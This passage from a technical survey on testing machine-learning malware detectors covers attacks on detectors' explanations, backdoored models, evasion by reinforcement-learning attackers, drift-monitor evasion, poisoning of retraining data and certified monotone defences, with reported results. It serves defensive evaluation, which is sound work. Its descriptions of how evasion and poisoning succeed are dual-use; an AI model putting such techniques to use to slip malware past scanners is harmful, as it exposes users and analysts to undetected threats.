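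| Explanation-only | Ignored | Altered | The Trojan's server disappears from the list of reasons, whether or not the detector flags the app | Malware author |
| Prediction-preserving | Preserved | Altered | The verdicts stay the same, but the explanations no longer show a reliance on play.google.com | Operator facing an audit, model supplier |
| Explanation-preserving | Altered | Preserved | A Trojan passes as benign and its attribution hardly changes, so a defence that looks for changed attributions lets it through | Malware author, model supplier |
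| Dual | Altered | Altered | A detector with a backdoor calls a Trojan benign and lists features that are common in benign apps | Model supplier working with a malware author |

Noppel built the dual attack in the last row into a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The other rows are invented examples.

An aim of preserving verdicts or explanations needs a point of comparison. For verdicts, Noppel usually prefers to measure accuracy against the true labels. Explanations should be compared with those an untampered model would have produced. If an attacker instead made them match an expert's notes, the close match might reveal the manipulation, because models trained without tampering don't match those notes as well.

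Published attacks cover these aims unevenly. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and wrote the ten most common attacks as formulas. With $f$ for the model and $g$ for the explanation method, their entry for a manipulated input is

$$x \to x' \;\Rightarrow\; g(f,x) \neq g(f,x') \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \approx f(x')$$

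which is a prediction-preserving attack. Only two of the ten formulas require the verdict to change, and both describe backdoors: a "red-herring" attack, which is a dual attack, and a "full disguise", which preserves the explanation. A tester who simply collects well-known attacks will mostly test cases in which the verdict stays the same.

### Three ways to change an explanation

An attacker who alters explanations may have a particular result in mind. Let $h(x)$ be the explanation of the original file, $h(\tilde{x})$ the explanation after the attack, and $d$ a measure of the distance between explanations. Noppel describes three aims, each as a quantity for the attacker to minimise:

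- Targeted: $d(h(\tilde{x}), e^*)$, where $e^*$ is one fixed explanation that the attacker wants for every file.
- Untargeted: $1/d(h(\tilde{x}), h(x))$, which is small when the new explanation is far from the original.
- Semitargeted: $d(h(\tilde{x}), \mu(h(x), x))$, where $\mu$ is a rule that turns each file's own explanation into the one the attacker wants.

A targeted attack might replace Drebin's five main reasons for flagging the GoldDream app with five harmless features, the same five shown for every other app. An untargeted attack would succeed with any list that contains none of the original five. A semitargeted attack might delete the server's address from the list, move the next feature up and leave the rest unchanged. Semitargeted and targeted attacks are the same for a single file and differ only across many files.

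The attacker's aim determines how to measure success. The semitargeted attack leaves four of the original five features in place, so the top-5 overlap with the original list is 80%. By that measure the attack looks like a near failure, although the analyst has lost the address that was worth blocking. A better test would check whether the address is gone and the other four features remain. Overlap with the attacker's chosen list is a useful measure for a targeted attack, while overlap with the original list suits an untargeted one.

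### What counts as a robust explanation

Defenders need a requirement that a system either meets or fails. Noppel builds such requirements, called robustness notions, from a condition that selects pairs of inputs and a rule that the explanations for each pair must satisfy.

The condition can be that the inputs are nearby, $d_X(x, \tilde{x}) \le r$, or that they get the same verdict, or both. There can also be no condition, in which case the demand applies to every pair. After scaling the two explanations so that only relative contributions count, the demand is one of these:

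- Equal: the explanations are identical.
- Similar: their distance is at most a fixed limit, $d_E(h(x), h(\tilde{x})) \le \delta$.
- Lipschitz: their distance is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, $d_E(h(x), h(\tilde{x})) \le K\,d_X(x, \tilde{x})$.

Four choices of condition and three demands make twelve requirements. Noppel arranges them in a hierarchy in which a stricter requirement implies a weaker one. Adding a condition weakens a requirement because the demand then covers fewer pairs. Three of the twelve are too strict to be useful. One of these, for instance, requires equal explanations for all files with the same verdict, so a detector that met it would give the same explanation for all malware.

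One lemma links the Lipschitz demand to similarity. Suppose a system meets the Lipschitz demand with $K = 2$ for all inputs within a radius of 0.1. Then for any such pair

$$d_E(h(x), h(\tilde{x})) \le 2 \times d_X(x, \tilde{x}) \le 2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$$

so the explanations are also similar, with a limit of 0.2. The reverse doesn't hold. A limit of 0.2 would allow explanations to differ by 0.2 even if the inputs were only 0.001 apart, where the Lipschitz demand allows 0.002. The lemma also works for features that are 0 or 1, with distance measured as the number of changed features. If each changed feature can move the explanation by at most 0.02, a budget of ten features can move it by at most 0.2.

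"Robust" can refer to different requirements. Noppel found that one group of researchers uses "attributional robustness" for the Lipschitz requirement, while others use it to mean that nearby inputs with the same verdict have similar explanations. Guarantees also differ in whether they cover every file or only inputs close to one file. Depending on the shape of the boundary between verdicts, there may be no single radius above zero that works for all files, so a guarantee for one file can't simply be extended to the rest.

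### When a stable explanation helps the attacker

A defender who expects prediction-preserving attacks can require similar explanations for nearby files with the same verdict. This doesn't restrict a dual attacker, who changes the verdict as well as the explanation. Requiring similar explanations for all nearby files, whatever their verdicts, would restrict the dual attacker, but it would help an explanation-preserving attacker, who wants to change the verdict without changing the explanation.

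To stop this attacker, the defender could require explanations to differ by some minimum amount whenever the verdicts differ. But an untargeted dual attacker, for whom any change in the explanation is enough, would then get one automatically by changing the verdict.

| Requirement for nearby files | Prediction-preserving attack | Untargeted dual attack | Explanation-preserving attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
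| Similar explanations if the verdicts are the same | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Similar explanations whatever the verdicts | Prevents it | Prevents it | Helps it |
| Different explanations if the verdicts differ | No effect | Helps it | Prevents it |

If the minimum change is larger than the maximum, the requirements in the last two rows contradict each other for any two nearby files with different verdicts.

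An example based on Drebin's explanations shows how a stable explanation can fail to reveal an attack. Suppose that the GoldDream app has only its five main features, whose weights total 3.67, that the threshold is 1, and that an attacker adds eight features with a weight of −0.4 each. The score falls to 3.67 − 3.2 = 0.47, so the verdict changes to benign. Each of the five original weights is larger in magnitude than 0.4, so the five most relevant features stay the same and the top-5 overlap is 100%. A program that checks that list for changes would miss the attack.

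Researchers have deliberately produced the same effect in other fields. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that makes a classifier give the attacker's chosen prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original. This undermines the assumption that a stable explanation means the decision can be trusted.

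*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proposes a different requirement. If an attacker changes the verdict by altering a few features, the explanation's top features should include the altered ones. The GoldDream list fails this test because it contains none of the eight added features. An attacker who only wants to change the list can still do so under this requirement, but the new list would point to the attack.

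Wang and Jia give the first proven guarantee against explanation-preserving attacks. Earlier theory mostly covered prediction-preserving ones. The guarantee applies only to classifiers that take a majority vote over many random subsets of the input's features. A feature's importance depends on how often the subsets containing it vote for the winning verdict, and a subset's vote can change only if the subset contains an altered feature. Their applications include text classifiers and language models, but not malware detectors.

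The conflict would also disappear if no change within the attacker's budget could alter the verdict. Dual and explanation-preserving attacks would then fail, and a defender could require similar explanations for nearby files. Noppel's experiments on image classifiers give this idea some support. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples to protect its verdicts, often protected explanations better than methods designed to protect them. But accuracy under attacks on the verdict only rose from 0% to somewhat over 40%, so attacks could still change many verdicts. It is still unclear how far the requirements conflict in practice.

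### Who reads the explanation

In the GoldDream example, the verdict is "benign", but the most relevant features include sending text messages and contacting a suspicious server. A person might notice this mismatch when a program misses it. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) presents an earlier framework that assumes a human reader who sees the input, the verdict and the explanation. The framework covers only attacks on the input, and sorts them by how this reader would interpret the result.

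If the verdict is right and the explanation is wrong, the reader may take the wrong action. If both are wrong, an explanation that supports the verdict can increase the reader's confidence in it, while one that supports neither the verdict nor the truth is likely to look odd. If the verdict is wrong and the explanation fits the truth, as with GoldDream, the reader may spot the contradiction unless the explanation is ambiguous enough to fit both. This suggests that, for a malware detector, explanation-preserving attacks are a greater danger to automatic defences and dual attacks are a greater danger to analysts.

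Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack in which an expert misjudges an input that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker changes the model's output to match the expert's mistake. In malware triage, an analyst might wrongly suspect a false alarm, and the attacker would then make the detector label the file benign. None of Noppel's categories distinguishes this case from others, because the dissertation deliberately leaves out human perception.

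The 2021 framework lists eight scenarios, based on the user's expertise and the explanation's purpose. Where decisions are automatic and nobody can intervene in time, the attacker needs to change only the verdict. The framework includes malware classification among its examples for users with no expertise, who would accept almost any explanation. That may describe a phone's owner, but it doesn't describe a security analyst well.

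An analyst fits the scenario for partial expertise better than the one for experts, who supposedly recognise a wrong verdict or explanation and can be misled only by ambiguity. An expert can often see what is in a photograph, but nobody can tell by looking at an app which of 545,000 features the detector relied on. In the partial-expertise scenario, the explanation has to agree with what the reader knows but can be false about the rest. A realistic test for GoldDream might therefore keep sendSMS in the list and replace only the server's address, since an analyst would expect an SMS Trojan to send text messages but may not know which server it uses.

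### Stating the adversary and reporting the result

Noppel lists 16 variants of the five attack types, because attacks on verdicts can also be targeted or untargeted. The only wrong verdict for a malicious file is "benign", so 11 variants remain. Combining these with four powers still gives 44 cases, without counting different budgets or levels of knowledge. Noppel suggests judging each case by how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do, but leaves matching attacks to real deployments for future work.

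For a malware scanner, the tester can start with who uses the explanations and who supplies the scanner's parts. If the scanner deletes files automatically and nothing uses its explanations, prediction-only attacks by malware authors and data suppliers are the priority. If analysts use the explanations for triage, the tester should add prediction-preserving attacks that hide useful evidence and dual attacks that make a benign verdict convincing. If a defence uses attributions, the tester should include explanation-preserving attacks. If the model was bought from outside, the tester should check for backdoors, and if the scanner is being audited, whether the explanations come from the model that produces the verdicts.

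Evaluators should define each adversary in writing before the test begins. For example, the adversary might be a malware author who knows the features but not the weights, can add up to ten features, and succeeds if the detector still flags the app but no longer lists the app's server among the top five reasons. This definition states the adversary's power, knowledge, budget and aim, and prevents evaluators from choosing a more flattering measure afterwards.

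An attack with two aims succeeds only if it achieves both on the same file. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts to change the verdict while preserving the explanation. If 600 change the verdict and 500 preserve the explanation, the joint success rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Noppel notes that earlier studies of adversarial training measured the robustness of predictions and explanations on different sets of attacked inputs, which makes the joint rate impossible to recover.

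Results also need a separate row for each adversary, because an average can hide large differences between them. Noppel used an adapted form of adversarial training to defend image classifiers against prediction-preserving attacks. The classifiers' accuracy was 100% under these attacks, which are designed to keep the prediction correct, and 0% under explanation-preserving attacks.

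## Testing detection under evasion, over time and after data poisoning

A detector can gradually become less accurate even when nobody attacks it, because malware and ordinary software both change after the model is trained. This process is known as drift. A tester should therefore measure the detector on files newer than its training data before adding attacks, so that errors caused by drift can be separated from those caused by the attacks.

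### Train on the past, test on the future

Drebin's detection rate of 94% came from a random split, which lets a model train on apps released in 2012 and then be tested on apps from 2010. A deployed scanner can't learn from future apps. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) called this temporal bias. They also described spatial bias, where the mix of malicious and benign files doesn't match what a deployed detector would meet. Published F1 scores for Android detectors had reached 0.99, and they argued that the two biases commonly inflate such results. They proposed constraints on how experimenters divide their data and used them to re-evaluate three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

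Under these constraints, every training file is older than every test file, and the test set contains a realistic share of malware. The experimenter also has to choose features using only the training files, because choosing them from the whole collection leaks information about later files into the model.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, show how much the split matters. Their collection has 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015. They chose the features and trained the models on apps from 2013 alone, then tested on later years. These are F1 scores in percent for three of the models, using features like Drebin's:

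| Model | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear support vector machine | 90.0 | 43.9 | 33.3 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Neural network | 90.6 | 43.1 | 28.2 |

The later scores vary widely between years, with standard deviations of 17 to 32 points. LightGBM's AUC fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 84.0% in 2018–2025, much less than its F1, so it still ranked most malware above most benign apps. Part of the fall in F1 probably comes from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, though F1 also depends on the share of malware in each year.

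Retraining recovers some of the loss. Kamol and colleagues tried an active learning method, which selects 400 new apps a month for labelling and retrains on them. It reached an F1 of 87.0% in 2016–2017 and 70.5% in 2018–2025. A second method, CADE, reached only 20.6% in the later period. The extended version of the original work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. A tester who plans to retrain the detector in use should therefore test it with the same retraining schedule and labelling budget.

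The McNdroid scores are still higher than they would be in real use. Kamol and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus products. They called an app malicious if at least four products flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. The discarded apps are probably harder to classify, and a deployed scanner would have to classify them too. Malware also makes up a larger share of the collection than it would in some deployments.

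### Hold the false positive rate fixed

Two detectors are comparable only if they raise false alarms at the same rate. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 Windows detectors and, where possible, set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. They kept that threshold when they moved on to files collected five years after the training data. They divided the newer files into four-month windows and averaged the F1 scores, giving each window $S_i$ a weight equal to its share of the files $D$:

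$$T(f) = \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|D|}\,\mathrm{F1}_i(f)$$

Suppose one window has 9,000 files and an F1 of 0.9, and another has 1,000 files and an F1 of 0.5. The average weighted by number of files is 0.86, and the plain average is 0.70. Ponte and colleagues prefer the weighted average because a small window can distort the plain one. But the number of files in a window often reflects how researchers collected them, and poor performance in a period matters even if the window has few files. Reporting the score for every window avoids having to choose between the two averages.

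The detectors ranked differently when the evaluation included performance over time and under attack. Models that use expert-designed features performed well on both. Most of the deep networks, which read raw bytes, performed well only right after deployment.

A threshold that gives 1% false positives today may not give 1% next year. Many studies can't check this, because they have no dates for their benign files and assume that benign software stays the same. In the McNdroid data, benign apps changed more from their 2013 form than malware did. A tester should therefore measure the false positive rate in every time window. A rise from 1% to 2% would double Drebin's 9,990 false alarms on the example scanner's million files.

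### Attacks that leave a working program

Once the tester has these figures, they can run an evasion attack to measure how much of the remaining detection an attacker can remove. A feature-space attack changes only the numbers that the model reads. A problem-space attack changes the program itself, and the detector then extracts the numbers from the altered file. The two are nearly the same for an image classifier, because the numbers it reads are the image's pixel values. For malware, a tester can find a row of zeros and ones that the detector classifies as benign without having a working program that would produce it.

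Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on problem-space attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019):

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only the kinds of change on a stated list.
- Preserved semantics: the altered program still does what it did before, which the tester checks with a suite of automated tests.
- Plausibility: the program looks realistic to someone who inspects it.
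- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive automatic clean-up steps that run before the model reads the file.

*DroidBreaker* (2026) accepts that attacks must use practical changes and preserve the malware's behaviour, but disputes that surviving clean-up and looking plausible should be strict requirements. It argues that no learned malware detector yet includes the clean-up steps that supposedly defeat careless attacks, and that nobody has tested plausibility on people. Both points are fair, but whether to impose these requirements depends on the system. If a scanner does strip unused code, the tester should run the attacked files through that step. Requiring plausibility is reasonable when a scanner's alerts go to analysts, but when nobody looks at the files, it only makes the test attacker weaker than a real one.

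Feature-space attacks remain useful as a quick stress test. If no change to a program's feature values within some limit can change the detector's classification, no real modification of the program within that limit can either. A successful feature-space attack proves less, because there may be no real program with the altered feature values.

### Twenty submissions and no scores

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of problem-space evasion on Android so far, with 379,680 attack evaluations. The attacker doesn't know the target's training data, model or scores. It can submit at most 20 versions of each malicious app and learns only whether the detector called each one malicious or benign. Real attackers have similar access. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found malware developers submitting drafts to public scanners and revising them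 until no scanner flagged them.

REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. It learns a general policy for choosing changes and deciding when to submit, using a substitute detector that the attacker has trained on other data. Every change comes from a fixed list and adds code from benign apps, so the malware's own code stays in place.

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, of which about 10% were malware. They combined seven kinds of detector, three feature sets and two training years to produce 42 targets. They attacked each target with policies from 42 substitutes, for a total of 1,764 pairs, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. In the matched pairs, the substitute and target shared the same kind of model, feature set and training year. All the attacks in the table had the same list of changes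 and the same 20 submissions.

| Attack | Success, matched pairs | Average submissions | Success, all pairs | Average submissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random changes | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The last row is the most instructive. Choosing changes and submission times at random evaded detection for 59.4% of the malware, about as often as two published attacks. Most of the danger therefore lies in the list of changes itself, and the learned policy adds about 19 points. (The three older attacks relied on information such as the target's scores. Here they could get scores only from the substitute, so the table understates what they do under their own assumptions.)

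Testing evasion takes less work if the tester makes attacked files once, against a substitute model, and reuses them on the target. McFadden and colleagues also tried this, and only 43.3% of the files that had evaded the substitute also evaded the target, compared with 78.8% when the policy could respond to the target's outputs. When the substitute differed from the target in model, features and training year, the corresponding rates for DRMD, the hardest detector to evade, were 4.2% and 41.1%. A tester who used only the premade files would have judged DRMD nearly secure, again because the attack was weak.

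A success rate should also be reported with the attack's query limit and strength. McFadden and colleagues plot success after each submission up to the twentieth, so an operator who allows only five submissions can read off the rate that applies. Ponte and colleagues measure attack strength as the number of bytes an attacker replaces or inserts, from a few bytes to several megabytes, and record the detection rate at each budget. They then reduce the resulting curve to the area under it. The curve is worth printing too, because very different detectors can both score about 0.5. One might lose half its detections at the smallest budget and no more at larger ones, while another catches everything up to half the largest budget and nothing beyond it.

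### Success rates leave out the malware that was already missed

McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that all seven detectors had caught. This makes the comparison fair, because a detector that catches only the most obvious malware would otherwise face an easier test. But the attack's success rate then has to be read together with recall. If a detector catches 600 of 1,000 malicious files and an attacker evades it with 78.8% of those, it still catches only about 127 of the 1,000.

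The choice of labels affects both detection and evasion results. When McFadden and colleagues required four antivirus products instead of two to agree that an app was malicious, the misclassification rate for malware from 2022 fell from 63.8% to 46.9%, and REPLICANT's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. The stricter labels made detection easier, but they also gave the attacker better substitutes and more detected malware to work on.

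Drift also makes evasion easier. The attack's success rate was 70.0% on malware from the target's training year, 78.7% on malware from the following year, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. A detector that passed an evasion test at launch therefore needs to be tested again later.

### Hardened detectors and new attacks

Adversarial training, or hardening, is one of the few defences that has repeatedly worked in experiments. McFadden and colleagues ran it for 15 rounds on each of the seven detectors, once with REPLICANT and once with APG. They then gave both attacks white-box access to the hardened detectors. The average success rates were:

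| Attack used in training | REPLICANT succeeds | APG succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

A random forest hardened with APG had a worse result than the averages suggest. It lost only 7.8% of detected malware to APG but 77.4% to REPLICANT. APG always picks the change that looks best at each step, so it kept producing similar training examples, and REPLICANT found other ways to evade detection. Testing a defence only with the attack used to build it can therefore overstate its robustness.

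Even the better defence depends on knowing which changes the attacker can make. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the possible changes. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with that half and 91.3% of the time with the full list. A low success rate after adversarial training therefore measures protection only against a particular list of changes, and a tester should leave some changes out of training to see how far the protection extends.

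Hardening also costs some ordinary performance. Average F1 in the first month fell from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT training, although the average over three years rose slightly, from 26.7% to 29.5%. Those three-year scores are too low for a useful scanner, which brings back the need to retrain. McFadden and colleagues compared five ways of maintaining a detector, with 400 newly labelled apps a month wherever they retrained:

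| Maintenance | F1 over three years | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then monthly retraining | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly retraining with new attacked files | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary retraining removed part of the protection, raising white-box evasion from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly attacked malware to each month's training data prevented most of that loss and left F1 almost unchanged. The attacks in this experiment were fixed policies from the training period, so the very low figures in the last row apply only to an attacker that stops learning while the defender continues. In the earlier test, where the attacker trained against the hardened detectors, success was 9.9%. A fair test over time would let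 the attacker update as well as the defender.

### Can a drift-adaptive detector be hardened?

Results on Windows are less encouraging. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied the detector AdvDA, which learns to represent old and new files in the same way so that it can adapt with few new labels. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024. Each month for five months, they adapted it with 500 labelled files and tested it on files from the following month. They set thresholds for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

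AdvDA turns each file into an image and classifies the image. Li and colleagues attacked it in two ways. PGD, the white-box attack from the phishing and traffic study, changed every pixel slightly, so it worked only in feature space. MalGuise altered real Windows programs while preserving their function, with access to the detector's score for each attempt. The table gives averages over the five months. The last column is a rough estimate of how many of 1,000 malicious files the detector would still catch, calculated by multiplying the detection rate by the share of malware on which MalGuise failed.

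| Training of the detector | Strong PGD succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Detection rate without attack | Caught under MalGuise, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 612 |
| Weak PGD, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 574 |
| Strong PGD, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 516 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 664 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 303 |

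Judged by MalGuise's success rate alone, the last detector is the best of the five. It would catch about half as much malware under attack as the detector with no hardening, because it misses more than two thirds of malware before anyone attacks it. It also took 18.4 hours to prepare each month, compared with 0.76 hours for the version that used only new files. (The estimates are rough because Li and colleagues, like McFadden and colleagues, attacked only malware that every model had caught.)

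Neither kind of hardening protected against the other attack. Training on weak PGD reduced that attack's success rate to 3.2%, but strong PGD, which has four times the budget, still succeeded 75.9% of the time. The differences in the MalGuise column between the unhardened model and the two PGD-trained models are too small to interpret, since the rates vary by 7 to 13 points from month to month.

PGD evaded AdvDA 100% of the time, but the images it altered need not correspond to any program, so an attacker who needs a working program might succeed less often. MalGuise evaded AdvDA only 12.9% of the time but succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues think this is because AdvDA's image model dampens small local changes. An attack designed for that model might do better.

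### Fooling the drift alarm as well

Many operators add a drift detector, which looks for files or scores that no longer resemble the training data. Its alarms can send files to an analyst or trigger retraining. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares retraining on a schedule, retraining only after an alarm, and never retraining, in 400 experiments. An attacker who keeps the detector from raising an alarm might both delay retraining and avoid review by an analyst.

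In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) count an attack as successful only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector leaves it out of the 500 most unusual files, which an analyst will inspect. The detector selects these 500 from one month's samples, either 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and prepares one set of changes to apply to all malware.

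Attacks on the classifier alone succeeded more often when they made bigger changes. On Android, success rose from 72.1% with up to 50 added features to 98.9% with up to 500. On the Windows data, it rose from 77.7% at the smallest budget for changes to 100% at the largest. But when attacks had to evade both the classifier and CADE, success could fall as the changes grew. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, and a heavily altered file can end up far from both the malicious and the benign centre, so CADE flags it for an analyst even though the classifier was fooled.

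Transcendent, the other drift detector in the study, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. A heavily altered file that lands deep on the benign side looks typical by this measure, so large changes are less risky for the attacker. Evaluators should therefore test the two detectors separately, with both small and large modification budgets.

Some monitors don't judge single files and instead watch the distribution of the detector's scores. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts the scores into bins and compares the share of scores in each bin before and after, $r_b$ and $c_b$:

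$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (c_b - r_b)\,\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

If the share of scores below 0.5 rises from 10% to 30%, the population stability index (PSI) with two bins is 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 is negligible and one over 0.25 indicates a large shift.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether an attacker can evade a Windows detector without moving this index. Their attack is white-box and works only in feature space, so it is a stress test. The budget is the most by which it can change each rescaled feature:

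| Budget | Malware called benign | Average PSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.103 |
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.175 |
| 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |

The attack became effective only at budgets that also shifted the scores a lot. Adding a KL divergence penalty for differences between the original and altered features reduced the PSI at the largest budget to 0.378, but the attack's success rate fell to 52.7%.

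At a still smaller budget of 0.0005, the PSI was only 0.0025 and the success rate was again 3.1%. Acharya and Zhang count as a success any malware that the detector calls benign after the attack, including files it would have missed anyway. The rate didn't change when the budget grew tenfold, which suggests that most of the 3.1% are such files and that the attack caused little evasion at these budgets.

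The high PSI values may also overstate how well the alarm works. Acharya and Zhang compared a set of malware before and after attacking all of it, but a real monitor would receive the attacker's files mixed with everyone else's. In the two-bin example, if only one file in a hundred came from the attacker and the rest kept their old distribution, the share of low scores would rise from 10% to 10.2% and the PSI would be about 0.00004. Anyone testing such an alarm should report what share of the files comes from the attacker.

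### Poisoned retraining data

Retraining on recent files gives attackers a way into the training data. Yang and colleagues assume that the defender collects files from platforms where anyone can upload, and that analysts label every file correctly. The attacker therefore plants a backdoor by adding the trigger to files that really are benign, so that the retrained model associates it with benign software. (An attacker can also use explanations to choose the features that make up the trigger.)

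With 1,000 poisoned files in the Windows training data, the trigger made the retrained classifier call 100% of malware benign. The figure was the same with only 100 poisoned files, less than half a percent of the original training set. Those numbers sound alarming, but Yang and colleagues used the same changes for evasion and as the trigger, so their evasion results show what the trigger does to a model that nobody has poisoned:

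| Data and size of the trigger | Success against a clean model | Success after poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows, smallest budget | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest budget | 100% | 100% |
| Android, up to 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, up to 500 features | 98.9% | 100.0% |

At the largest budgets, there was almost no room for poisoning to increase the success rate. Its effect is visible only with small triggers, where it raised success by about 8 percentage points on Windows and 16 on Android. With a different set of changes, computed on a small substitute for the drift detector, success on Windows at the smallest budget fell from 78.5% to 73.7% after poisoning. A poisoning test needs this comparison with a clean model. It should also confirm that the poisoned model still performs normally on files without the trigger, since a visible loss of accuracy would reveal the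 attack.

Poisoning the drift detector can also make an attack less effective. Adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the rate of success against the classifier and drift detector together. CADE's network has to separate the poisoned files, and when there is too little space to do this near the benign centre, it moves files with the trigger outwards. In one Windows experiment with a small network, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled their average distance from the benign centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger network showed no such steady increase on the same data, so defenders shouldn't rely on this effect.

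Yang and colleagues simplified the retraining by poisoning every newly added file. In practice, new training data would be selected from a mix of the attacker's files and ordinary ones, and the number of the attacker's files that get through is also worth measuring.

### What a guarantee covers

All of these tests report that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, define it for malware as follows. Let $M$ be the set of changes available to the attacker, and write $P \preceq_M P'$ if those changes can turn program $P$ into $P'$. With $\phi$ for the step that extracts the features and $t$ for the threshold, the detector $f$ is robust if

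$$P \preceq_M P' \ \text{ and } \ f(\phi(P)) \ge t \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge t$$

This means the attacker can't turn detected malware into undetected malware, however large the change. Allowing changes of any size suits malware better than the tight limits common in image research, because a program can double in length and still work.

A detector can meet the definition by being monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature is added. If the attacker can only add features, the attacked file scores at least as high as the original. The earlier attack on GoldDream's score relied on adding features with negative weights, so it would be impossible against a monotone linear model, which has none. The proof holds against a white-box attacker with unlimited submissions.

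The drawback of a monotone model is that nothing can count as evidence that a file is benign. Gimenez and colleagues measured the effect on Windows malware detection, using 40 features chosen because attackers can't easily reduce them. A monotone neural network had an AUC of 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary one. For models made of decision trees, the AUC was 76.2% with the monotone constraint and 92.3% without it.

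The proof also requires features whose values an attacker can't lower. On EMBER, a widely used set of Windows features, the monotone network resisted 71.5% of attacks, while the ordinary network resisted 82.0%. EMBER includes the proportions of different bytes in a file, and an attacker can lower the proportion of one byte by adding others. A monotone model that uses such features has the drawbacks of monotonicity without the guarantee.

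In principle, the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Gimenez and colleagues proved that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one after a suitable transformation of its features. For example, if an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone model can safely use the sum. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. On EMBER it had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of attacks. But it can learn only from the attacks it has seen, so the 96.0% is a test result and not a proven guarantee.

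Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce the loss of detection in a different way for Android. One study they cite found that earlier monotone detectors lost about 13% of their detection rate. Their detector, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. If sending text messages gives (3, 0) and a game library gives (−5, 2), adding them gives (−2, 2), so the game library cancels the evidence of malware. Taking the larger value in each position gives (3, 2), which keeps the evidence. MalSets then uses a monotone function to turn these numbers into a score. It can also read features that didn't exist when it was trained, which matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period never appeared in the training year. None of the five families of attack tested evaded it, and it had the highest F1 of all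 the detectors under attack.

That guarantee covers only attacks that add features. Herzog and colleagues leave out attacks that remove or disguise features, although they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible. The guarantee also covers only the verdict, not the explanation. In a monotone linear detector, an attacker could add five features with larger weights than GoldDream's original five. The score would rise and the detector would still flag the app, but none of the true reasons would remain in the explanation's top five features.

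Other certificates rely on voting. One type cuts a file into chunks, classifies each chunk and takes the majority. If the classifier labels 70 of 100 chunks malicious, an attacker who can alter at most 19 chunks can't change the verdict, because at least 51 malicious votes would remain. But an attacker who can append chunks could add 41 that the classifier labels benign and win the vote 71 to 70, so the certificate has to cover the kind of change the attacker can make. A related method, randomised smoothing, takes the vote over many noisy copies of the file, and *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adapts it to the discrete features that malware detectors use.

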